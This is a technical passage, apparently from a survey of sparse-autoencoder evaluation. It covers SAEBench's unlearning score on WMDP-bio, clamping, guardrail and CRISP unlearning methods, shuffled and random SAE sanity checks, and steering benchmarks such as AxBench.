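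Two limits, two set sizes and four strengths make 16 settings. After running the model on both sets of questions under every setting, Karvonen and colleagues discard the settings with an MMLU accuracy of 0.99 or less and take the lowest WMDP-bio accuracy among the rest. Both accuracies cover only questions that the unedited model answers correctly in every order. In this invented example, four of the settings gave these results:

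| Setting | MMLU accuracy | WMDP-bio accuracy | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 latents at −25 | 1.000 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 10 latents at −100 | 0.997 | 0.87 | Yes |
| 20 latents at −100 | 0.993 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 20 latents at −200 | 0.961 | 0.52 | No |

The result is 0.80, even though the strongest setting removed far more.

Karvonen and colleagues describe this final quantity as an accuracy, for which lower is better, but they also write that better unlearning earns a higher score and that layers where the edit fails score near zero. These statements agree if the published score is

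$$S = 1 - \min_{\text{MMLU} > 0.99} A_{\text{WMDP-bio}} ,$$

which makes the example's score 0.20. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, a paper on a new SAE design, state explicitly that they report one minus the original score so that higher is better. Anyone comparing figures from different papers should check which version each one uses.

A score of 0 means that no eligible setting made the model miss any WMDP-bio question. A model that only guessed would score about 0.75. A score of 1 is not a realistic target because the model would have to systematically choose wrong answers, which a lack of knowledge alone would not cause.

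The SAEBench paper calls the model only Gemma-2-2B, the name of the base version, and doesn't specify whether the base or instruction-tuned version answers the questions. The instruction-tuned version seems more likely. Farrell, Lau and Conmy worked on SAEBench's implementation, and they had used gemma-2-2b-it in 2024 because it answered WMDP-bio better than the base model. Muhamed and colleagues also used gemma-2-2b-it when they followed SAEBench's rule for selecting questions.

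The public SAEs were trained on the base version, but this probably matters little. When Farrell and colleagues replaced activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the prediction loss rose by 0.863 in the base model and 0.886 in the tuned one. The choice of version matters more for which questions pass the filter.

### What can move the score

The score comes from the best of 16 settings, so a typical setting would do worse. The SAEBench paper doesn't describe setting aside any questions for choosing the setting, so some of the apparent success may be luck on these particular questions. The MMLU limit also creates a sharp cut-off. With the 305 MMLU questions that Muhamed and colleagues had after filtering, a fourth wrong answer makes a setting ineligible. In the invented example, a slightly looser limit on side effects would raise the score from 0.20 to 0.48.

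Unlearning worked best in the earlier layers. Karvonen and colleagues tested Gemma Scope SAEs on layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B. In layers 19 and 31, scores were close to zero at every width, from 16,000 latents to a million.

An SAE in a late layer can score near zero even if it has biology latents. Karvonen and colleagues point out, in discussing first-letter latents, that ablating a latent on a word stops having any effect once the model has moved the relevant information to the final token. The same may be true here. Biology latents are mostly active on the words of the question and its options, but the model produces its answer at the end of the prompt. If the information it needs has already moved there, changing the earlier tokens has no effect. Scores therefore can't be used to compare the quality of SAEs from different layers.

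The test also covers only one topic. Karvonen and colleagues considered several unlearning datasets, but Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one for it to be usable. An SAE that represents biology well would score highly even if it represented chemistry or computer security badly.

The most serious gap is that the side-effect checks barely cover biology. None of the four MMLU subjects is biology, although human aging comes close, and WikiText, on which the chosen latents must rarely activate, is general text. An edit that made the model useless for all biology, including school biology, could therefore get a top score. SAEBench measures whether an SAE can separate biology from history and computer science, which is easier than separating hazardous biology from other biology.

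### Removing knowledge or disrupting the model

Clamping does not change the model's weights, so the knowledge is still in them, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those meant to remove knowledge and those meant to suppress its effect on the output, and place both SAE editing and RMU in the second group. They also review evidence that supposedly unlearned knowledge can often be recovered, so low accuracy after an edit does not show that the knowledge is gone.

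Low accuracy could also mean only that the encoder detects biology and the clamp then disrupts whatever the model is doing. Farrell and colleagues took this possibility from earlier work suggesting that RMU works partly by detecting hazardous prompts and overwriting the activation with a large vector. To test it, they kept the original encoder as the trigger but changed the direction of the push, clamping a randomly selected latent whenever a chosen biology latent was active. If disruption were the whole explanation, a push in any direction should lower accuracy.

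In gemma-2-2b-it, random directions removed much less knowledge than the biology latents' own directions and did more damage to predictions on web text, so the latents' directions mattered. In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones. The two experiments also differed in the SAE, the layer and the way of choosing latents, so we can't tell what caused the difference. But the gemma-2b-it result shows that successful unlearning in this kind of test doesn't establish that the latents' decoder directions represent the knowledge.

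Multiple-choice accuracy makes it hard to tell whether an edited model lacks the knowledge or has stopped processing the questions properly. After RMU, gemma-2b-it chose option A on 62% of questions, compared with 25% before, which is a sign that it was no longer processing them properly. Reading what the edited model writes about biology would help to distinguish the two, but neither WMDP-bio nor the four MMLU subjects requires written answers.

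### Clamping less often

Several later methods also clamp latents, but more selectively. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (Khoriaty, Shportko et al., 2025) presents two, applied to layer 7 of the base model gemma-2-2b. Both use latents chosen by comparing hazardous biology with harmless biology rather than with WikiText. Clamp Prime clamps a latent only when its activation exceeds a small threshold instead of zero. When any of the biology latents exceeds the threshold, Refusal Clamp instead clamps one other latent, which an automatic description links to refusing requests.

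| Method | WMDP-bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.586 | 0.571 |
| RMU | 0.315 | 0.583 |
| Clamp Prime | 0.299 | 0.552 |
| Refusal Clamp | 0.272 | 0.535 |

These accuracies cover all the questions, so chance is 0.25 and the unedited model starts below 1. Refusal Clamp reduced accuracy on WMDP-bio almost to chance, but it also removed about a tenth of the model's above-chance performance on the MMLU subjects. RMU removed nearly as much hazardous knowledge with no loss on MMLU. Khoriaty and colleagues still rank Refusal Clamp first on a measure that multiplies the share of MMLU performance retained by the share of WMDP-bio performance lost. Refusal Clamp scores 0.823 on this measure and RMU scores 0.807.

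Refusal Clamp is also hard to interpret as removing a concept. It sets the refusal latent to −500, which pushes the activation away from that latent's direction. If the latent's description is right, the edit should make refusals less likely. In a small test with a question from WMDP-bio, both the Refusal Clamp model and the RMU model produced gibberish, as we would expect from disruption.

Muhamed and colleagues made the decision for a whole input instead of token by token. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, calculates the share of tokens on which at least one of the chosen latents is active:

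$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\,h_j(t) > 0 \ \text{for some chosen } j\,\big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $h_j(t)$ is the activation of latent $j$ on token $t$. If $\rho(x)$ is higher than it is for 95% of WikiText passages, the method clamps all the chosen latents on every token. Otherwise it changes nothing. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10. A history question that mentions an epidemic might activate a biology latent on 3 of its 100 tokens. Ordinary clamping would alter those 3 tokens, but the guardrail would prevent any change. If a biology question had active latents on 40 of its 100 tokens, the method would clamp the latents on all 100, including the 60 that ordinary clamping would not alter.

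The guardrail lowered WMDP-bio accuracy on gemma-2-2b-it to 29.64%, with MMLU accuracy at 99.34%. SAEBench's formula, $1 - A$, gives scores of 0.70 for the guardrail, 0.50 for RMU and 0.41 for ordinary clamping. The guardrail used a public Gemma Scope SAE, so much better unlearning did not require a new kind of dictionary. SAEBench's score therefore depends on its fixed procedure as well as on the SAE, and it can understate what the SAE's latents make possible.

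Muhamed and colleagues choose latents by their mean squared activation on hazardous text relative to other text. They justify this with a simplified model in which the effect of ablating latent $j$ on the output is

$$\frac{\lVert u_j \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[h_j^2\big],$$

where $u_j$ is the change in the output per unit of activation and $\sigma$ is a fixed noise level. Comparing the same latent on two sets of text cancels $u_j$. But the method then ranks the remaining latents by their activation on hazardous text alone, and there $u_j$ doesn't cancel. A latent can rank highly because it is strongly active even if the output barely responds to it.

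*Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ARIA, a method that leaves activations unedited. ARIA trains a simple classifier on how often and how strongly latents are active while the model generates text. When the classifier detects the unwanted topic, ARIA replaces the response with "I don't know"; otherwise the original model continues unchanged. The paper reports a large fall in accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which it used instead of the biology ones, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

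They also prove that, if the replacement itself reveals nothing, the average leak of unwanted knowledge is at most the classifier's miss rate times the worst possible leak. The false alarm rate similarly limits the average harm to other uses. The proof relies only on detection and doesn't use the decoder. ARIA may be a practical way to control a model's output, but its success is evidence that latents can recognise a topic, not that an edit through them can remove it.

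### Changing the weights

Anyone who has a copy of the model can switch off a clamp or a detector, so these methods suit models available only through a company's servers. In *CRISP*, Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) use an SAE to guide training that changes the model itself, so the finished model runs without the SAE. They first find latents that are active more often, and more strongly, on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field. They then train the model to make these latents less active on the hazardous text. Two further terms in the loss keep the model's activations on the harmless text close to the original and preserve its ability to write coherently about the subject.

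The CRISP evaluation includes ordinary biology questions from high school and college exams, which are the main thing missing from SAEBench's evaluation. It uses half of the questions to choose settings and the other half to report results. The table compares CRISP with RMU and with ELM, which trains the model to treat the hazardous topic like a harmless one. The fluency score is a language model's rating, from 0 to 2, of the edited model's writing about biology.

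| Model and method | WMDP-bio accuracy | Ordinary biology | All of MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
| CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
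| CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |

On Gemma-2-2B, all three methods brought WMDP-bio accuracy close to chance. CRISP removed slightly less than the others, but it lowered scores on ordinary biology by less than one point, compared with 6.5 for RMU and almost 15 for ELM. On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP removed the most and still did the least damage to ordinary biology. These results are better evidence of selective editing than a high SAEBench score, because the knowledge to keep is close to the knowledge to suppress. However, fluency fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on Llama, which suggests that some disruption remains.

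CRISP makes a lasting change to the model, but it may not erase the knowledge. It uses LoRA, which trains small additional matrices and keeps the original weights frozen. Ren and colleagues argue that this kind of training can't erase what a model has learned, whatever loss it uses.

*Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a related approach to diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. At each of three layers, it selects the 64 latents whose mean squared activation on hazardous text most exceeds their mean squared activation on other text. It uses the space spanned by these latents' decoder directions, whereas CRISP's training signal for removal comes only from the encoder. The paper tests cybersecurity knowledge and explicitly treats accuracy on the WMDP questions as a proxy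 for suppression.

The figures from these papers can't be combined into one ranking. In tests by Muhamed and colleagues, RMU halved the number of WMDP-bio questions that gemma-2-2b-it answered correctly. In tests by Ashuach and colleagues, it brought the base model's accuracy on WMDP-bio close to chance but lowered MMLU accuracy more. The teams used different versions of the model, different subsets of the questions and different limits on side effects, and each tuned RMU separately.

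## What broken and random autoencoders score

An experimenter can find out what a test depends on by running it on a deliberately broken SAE. If the score doesn't fall, the test can't detect that kind of damage. Chanin did this with RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and also with automated interpretability and sparse probing, which involve no editing. The audit leaves out Unlearning, which needs a chat model, whereas the other tests use base models.

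### A shuffled decoder

Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The shuffled SAE kept the encoder but randomly reassigned the decoder directions among the latents, so a latent that is active on text about dentists might write a direction that used to belong to a latent for semicolons. The random SAE had random weights and the same activation threshold for every latent, chosen to keep L0 at about 125, as in the original. Otherwise, its scores might have differed just because more or fewer latents were active.

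| Test | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 ± 0.010 | 0.790 ± 0.005 | 0.694 ± 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 ± 0.004 | 0.857 ± 0.005 | 0.744 ± 0.008 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 ± 0.025 | −0.002 ± 0.039 | −0.002 ± 0.001 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 ± 0.029 | 0.004 ± 0.008 | 0.002 ± 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 ± 0.004 | 0.290 ± 0.002 | 0.291 ± 0.002 |

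The figures are means and standard deviations over three runs. To save compute, Chanin used fewer datasets and latents than SAEBench does by default, so the original SAE's SCR score is 0.208 here but 0.287 under the default settings.

The first two scores stay the same, within noise, because neither test uses the decoder. If a latent was accurately described as "text about dentists" before the shuffle, that description is still accurate, but ablating the latent would now remove the direction for semicolons. Using a better model to write or judge the descriptions would not reveal the damage either.

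The random SAE did worse on both of these tests, but its scores look respectable. Chanin warns that someone might mistake its sparse probing score of 0.744 for a sign of a weak but meaningful SAE. Its automated interpretability score of 0.694 is also easy to misread, since a judge that always answered "inactive" could get about 0.71. Even the original SAE scores only 0.08 above that.

SCR's score disappears because a latent is useful only if its activity differs between women's and men's biographies and its direction aligns with the probe. Few latents have either property, and after the shuffle a latent has both only by chance.

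The TPP result is weaker evidence. The score fell by 0.042, which is only about one and a half times the standard deviation of the original SAE's three runs, although Chanin describes the fall as well outside the noise. Ablating ten latents barely changes probe accuracy even in the original SAE, so its score could not fall much.

### Why RAVEL falls below 0.5

RAVEL's score of 0.290 is well below the floor of about 0.5, probably because RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error term. In the earlier example with three-number activations, two latents with values of 2 and 5 rebuilt $(5.2,\ 3.9,\ 0.3)$ as $(5, 4, 0)$. If a shuffle gave them the directions $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ instead, the reconstruction would be $(0, 2, 5)$.

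SCR and TPP would add the missing part back, but RAVEL passes $(0, 2, 5)$ on to the later layers even if the mask selects no latents. That vector is further from the original activation than a vector of zeros, so the model may lose its facts about the city before any swap.

The score itself suggests damage of this kind. It is the mean of Cause and Isolation, so the two add up to 0.58, and Isolation can be no higher than that. The model therefore gave wrong answers to at least 42% of the questions about facts that should have stayed the same. (Chanin's appendix calls Isolation the combined score, but the audit's own figures fit the usual definition.)

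Two further points support the explanation. The shuffled and random SAEs have different encoders, but their RAVEL scores differ by only 0.001, as we would expect if both replace the activation with something that later layers can't use. RAVEL also trains its mask, and a trained mask should not score as low as 0.29 if the error term is included, because a mask that selected nothing would then leave the model unchanged and score about 0.5.

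This explanation is an inference that assumes the benchmark's software follows the procedure Karvonen and colleagues describe. Rerunning the shuffled SAE with the error term added back would test it directly. If it is right, the score should rise to about 0.5. About half of the fall from 0.697 would then come from losing a working edit, and the rest from the ruined reconstruction.

### Training around a random part

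Chanin's results suggest that an SAE can't score well on an editing test unless its directions mean something. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that partly random SAEs match fully trained ones on description (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing, which was tested only with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

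Three kinds of baseline autoencoder each have one part fixed or nearly fixed at random values, and the remaining parts are trained on 500 million tokens. In the frozen decoder baseline, the decoder directions stay at their random values, and the encoder learns when to use each one. In the frozen encoder baseline, random encoder directions determine what each latent responds to, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen decoder baseline, the encoder trains freely, and each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

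The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest activations across a batch of tokens. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
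| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance-matched | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance-matched | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | 0.400 |

In the covariance-matched versions, Korznikov and colleagues drew the random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so these directions contain some information about the model.

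No single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing came from the covariance-matched frozen decoder, and the 0.73 for editing came from the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder's RAVEL score of 0.562 also looks better than it is, because the floor is 0.5. It is 0.062 above that floor, compared with 0.220 for the trained SAE.

The significance tests show the same divide between completely frozen and soft-frozen baselines. They cover two SAE designs and three layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and one in Llama-3-8B. The trained SAE had a significantly higher RAVEL score in 20 of the 24 comparisons with baselines that had a completely frozen part. None of the six comparisons with a soft-frozen decoder was significant. Those six tests could miss a difference of several points, because each SAE had only three runs and standard deviations were about 0.04 on layer 12, but they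 give no sign that the trained SAE is better.

The results from the other two layers, layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, add little. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL there, barely better than an edit that does nothing, so a random baseline can match them without being able to edit anything.

One Llama baseline had an explained variance of 0.000 and classified texts at exactly chance level, so its latents apparently carried no information. It still scored 0.485 on RAVEL, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE.

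A useless reconstruction barely lowered that baseline's score, whereas on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B the two SAEs with the worst reconstructions scored 0.400 and 0.423. The choice of layer may explain the difference, in which case the baseline doesn't count against the explanation for Chanin's 0.290. As with unlearning in late layers, the model may already have moved the information to later tokens, so that replacing the activation at the city's name does little harm and swapping latents there has little of the intended effect. Both effects push the score towards 0.5, which would also explain why the trained SAEs did so badly in those layers.

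### Where the two papers agree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from when the SAE was damaged. Chanin broke a trained SAE without retraining it, so each latent's direction was unrelated to its activity. Korznikov and colleagues fixed the random part before training, so the rest of the SAE adapted to it. The encoder can learn to activate a latent where its frozen random direction is useful, or, if the encoder is the frozen part, the decoder can learn which direction to write when a random pattern appears.

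Both papers tested sparse probing on random encoders, and their results on this test are very similar. With five latents, Chanin's random SAE scored 0.114 below the original, and Korznikov and colleagues' frozen encoder scored 0.118 below the trained SAE. The papers differ mainly in how they describe the gap. Chanin says the score crashes, while Korznikov and colleagues call the results competitive.

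Training the decoder raises the RAVEL score even when the encoder is random. Chanin's SAE, which has a random encoder and a random decoder, scored 0.291. The frozen encoder baseline, which has a random encoder and a trained decoder, scored 0.641. The two SAEs also differ in width and L0, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The description scores also depend only on the encoder, so they give no information about the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents per SAE with a test in which half of the sequences activated the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen SAE averaged 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. They conclude that latents can be highly interpretable even when their directions stay close to random, but the soft-frozen SAE's encoder was fully trained. When they froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

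The frozen encoder baseline scored 0.641 on RAVEL, even though most of its latents were hard to describe. This resembles the earlier finding that a trained mask over ordinary neurons often edits as well as one over SAE latents. Given thousands of labelled swaps, gradient descent can find a partly successful edit using features that people struggle to interpret.

### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

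The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest evidence against RAVEL, so it matters how much its directions can learn. Korznikov and colleagues argue that these directions can represent the model's features only by luck. A feature could match one of them only if it had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with one of the 73,728 starting directions. They put the chance of this for any given feature at less than $5 \times 10^{-316}$ in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

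That calculation rules out an exact match, but an edit may not need one. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a component of $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ at right angles to it, and training can point that component in any direction perpendicular to the start. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so a component of 0.6 is enough for training to align the direction with a target much more closely than chance would.

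Several such latents together can produce an accurate edit. Suppose a swap changes 16 latents by one unit each, and each latent's direction has a component of 0.6 along the country direction and 0.8 along a random direction of its own. The country components add up to $16 \times 0.6 = 9.6$. The random components are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their sum has a length of only about $\sqrt{16} \times 0.8 = 3.2$. The combined change has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the country direction, compared with 0.6 for each latent alone. At an L0 of 160, a swap can change as many as 320 latents.

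Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit. In the table, the learned component is the largest each limit allows, and the last row is for the frozen decoder.

| Minimum cosine similarity with the start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.681 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.430 | 0.562 |

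The RAVEL score falls by only 0.047 as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95, which the paper emphasises, but it falls by a further 0.119 when the decoder is completely frozen. Explained variance follows the same pattern. The small learned component therefore seems to account for much of the performance, which is hard to reconcile with the view that random directions are enough.

Korznikov and colleagues anticipate the reply that latents may be meaningful only as groups. They answer that researchers label and steer single latents, and that a dictionary whose latents worked only in groups would undermine those uses. This is a fair objection to treating a RAVEL score as evidence about single latents. In the example, editing the group changes the country almost perfectly, but changing just one of the 16 latents would add more noise than information about the country.

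A separate experiment shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the right directions either. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. The data had no correlations between features, so the experiment can't show how the same designs would do on a real model.

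### SAEs trained on an untrained model

Another control trains an ordinary SAE on a randomised language model. The model has learned nothing about professions or cities, so the SAE has no learned concepts to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) state their main finding in their paper's title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

Karvonen and colleagues followed this up by training two sets of TopK SAEs on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, one on the finished model and one on the same model before any training, using 100 million tokens for each. The SAEs from the finished model scored clearly higher on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly higher on automated interpretability. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their slight difference from Heap and colleagues' result may come partly from the scoring method. Heap and colleagues used "fuzzing",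 in which the judge checks whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent, instead of having it judge whole passages.

On TPP, the SAEs from the untrained model scored higher. Karvonen and colleagues don't think this shows the test is bad, because the probes on the untrained model start from a much lower accuracy. Probes on the residual stream, for example, reached 94% accuracy in the trained model and 84% in the untrained one.

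The untrained model's lower starting accuracy is a good reason not to compare the two scores, but it doesn't explain why the untrained model scored higher. If TPP's probes started at about 94% on the trained model and 84% on the untrained one, and chance is 50%, they could lose 44 and 34 points respectively, which would favour the trained model. A more plausible explanation is that the untrained model's probes have less redundant evidence to draw on, so removing a few latents changes more of their predictions. If so, TPP can penalise a model for representing a concept well.

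### What a good score rules out

An SCR score well above zero, or a RAVEL score well above 0.5, rules out an SAE whose directions are unrelated to when its latents are active. Accurate descriptions and good sparse probing results can't rule out such an SAE. For TPP, the evidence at ten latents is too noisy to say the same confidently. Neither paper tested Unlearning, but in one of the two models Farrell and colleagues used, random directions worked as well as the real ones.

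A good RAVEL score does not show that any single latent matches a feature of the model, since a dictionary of mostly random directions can score just as well. SCR and TPP might be better at detecting such a dictionary because they allow only a fixed number of latents, while RAVEL's mask can select any number. If each latent carries just part of a concept, ablating ten of them should remove less of the concept than it would in an SAE with cleaner latents. This is a prediction, since Korznikov and colleagues did not run either test on their baselines.

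Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, run every test on them, and judge each test by the gap between the new design and the baselines. This takes a lot of compute, about 12 hours on one high-end GPU for each SAE they trained. Shuffling the decoder of a trained SAE requires no further training, so it is a quick first check, but it can detect only a test that ignores the decoder altogether.

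## Well-described latents that do not change what the model says

Saying that a latent represents a concept can mean three things: that a description of the concept predicts when the latent is active, that a probe can detect the concept in the vector the latent adds to the activation, or that changing the latent changes the model's output in the way the description suggests. The first does not guarantee either of the others. For example, when Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder, each latent was still active on the same inputs but added an unrelated direction to the activation.

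The automated interpretability score measures only whether a description predicts when a latent is active, and SCR and TPP measure only what a probe can detect. RAVEL and Unlearning measure the model's output, but neither selects latents by their descriptions. None of these tests shows whether someone who picks a latent to edit by its description will get the expected change in output.

Researchers have mostly studied that question through steering, which adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction to the activation while the model writes:

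$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

Here $m_j$ is a typical high activation for the latent, and the steering factor $\alpha$ sets the strength. Steering adds a concept and ablation removes one, so a latent can work for one edit but not the other.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, describe a latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model that is active on the word "primary". Its decoder direction is also easy to interpret, because the five tokens it points to most strongly are all spellings of "primary". They steered with this latent while the model continued the phrase "She saw a". The model wrote about a woman in the distance at a low strength and about a teacher at a medium strength. At a high strength, it repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". No strength produced fluent text about anything primary. A latent in layer 22 worked much better.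 At the right strength, it made the model describe a girl with messy hair, although "hair" was not among the tokens that activated it most.

### Input latents and output latents

Arad and colleagues call the "primary" latent an input feature and the "hair" latent an output feature. To tell them apart, they first list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction would promote if it went straight to the model's final step, where activations become word scores. Call this list $\ell$. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens, $T$, that appear in the list:

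$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the token from $\ell$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions. With $p$ for its probability, $r$ for its rank and $|V|$ for the size of the vocabulary,

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}} .$$

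The bracketed term is close to 1 for any token near the top, so the output score is roughly the probability the model now gives the best token on the list. The "primary" latent had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" latent scored 0 on input and 0.81 on output.

Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random latents in each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and near-zero output scores. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both, and those that did often promoted a word that commonly follows the expected one, as when a latent for "contact" made the model write "lenses".

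Latents with high output scores also steered better. Across all latents, 20-token continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Among latents with output scores of at least 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. This test is partly circular, because it counts the same tokens that define the output score. The input score also depends on the decoder, so it differs from a description score. A latent that is reliably active just before the word "hair" could have an excellent description and still get an input score of 0.

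### AxBench: detecting a concept and producing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison that avoids the circularity by having a language model judge the text. It takes 500 descriptions of Gemma Scope latents for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, and treats each description as a concept to detect and to produce.

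For detection, each method scored passages for the presence of the concept. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random passage with the concept outscores a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For steering, the model answered ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 strengths. Five instructions served to choose the strength and five to evaluate it. The judge rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), and the score is their harmonic mean:

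$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

A zero on any of the three makes the whole score zero, so a fluent answer without the concept scores zero, as does a string of repeated words.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
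| SAE latent that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on passages without the concept from the average on passages with it, and uses the result to steer the model. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to steer the model. These two methods and the probe used 144 labelled examples per concept.

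Prompting steered more than five times as well as the SAE latents, and simple subtraction also beat them. But the latents with matching descriptions detected their concepts rather poorly, so they were not clean examples of well-described latents. Wu and colleagues accept that shallow descriptions explain some of the SAEs' poor performance. Choosing latents by how well they detect the concept on the labelled examples gives a better test of the gap. This raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

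The same gap is even wider for the linear probe, which is nearly the best at detection and nearly the worst at steering. One likely reason is that the direction that best separates two groups of activations may not be the direction in which they differ on average. Suppose a concept moves activations by $(1, 0)$, while unrelated variation moves them along $(1, 1)$. A good probe ignores that variation by using the direction $(1, -1)$. Steering along $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept leaves unchanged. Difference in means would recover $(1, 0)$.

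### How much better selection helps

Arad and colleagues replied to AxBench by removing latents with low output scores before steering. On Gemma-2-9B, they report a two- to threefold improvement over the published SAE results.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, unfiltered, as Arad and colleagues measured | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
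| ReFT-r1, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as Wu and colleagues reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Much of that improvement was there before any filtering. Filtering raised Arad and colleagues' scores to 1.9 times their unfiltered level in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. They suggest their higher starting point may come from a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge.

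The order of averaging may matter too. The filtered SAEs' scores come from averaging each rating over a concept's five answers and then taking the harmonic mean, whereas Wu and colleagues appear to have taken the harmonic mean for each answer first. For example, if one answer gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2 and another gets 0, 2 and 2, each scores zero separately, but their average ratings of 1, 1 and 2 have a harmonic mean of 1.2. If the two papers differ in this way, comparing the filtered SAEs with the published scores of other methods favours the SAEs.

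Filtering also removes a concept from the average when its latent fails the filter, whereas the other methods had to handle all 500 concepts. The results show that some latents steer well and can be found with little compute, but not that the SAE has a usable latent for every concept someone might want.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) make the stronger claim that SAE steering comes close to LoRA's performance on AxBench when a supervised procedure both selects and labels the latents. They call the result a partial rebuttal, and LoRA itself scored well below prompting. The procedure also needs labelled data, so it loses some of the appeal of a dictionary that learns concepts without it. However, they report that even when they used only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure, the latents they chose were surprisingly effective at producing what their labels described.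 This suggests that a good enough description can help find latents that steer the model.
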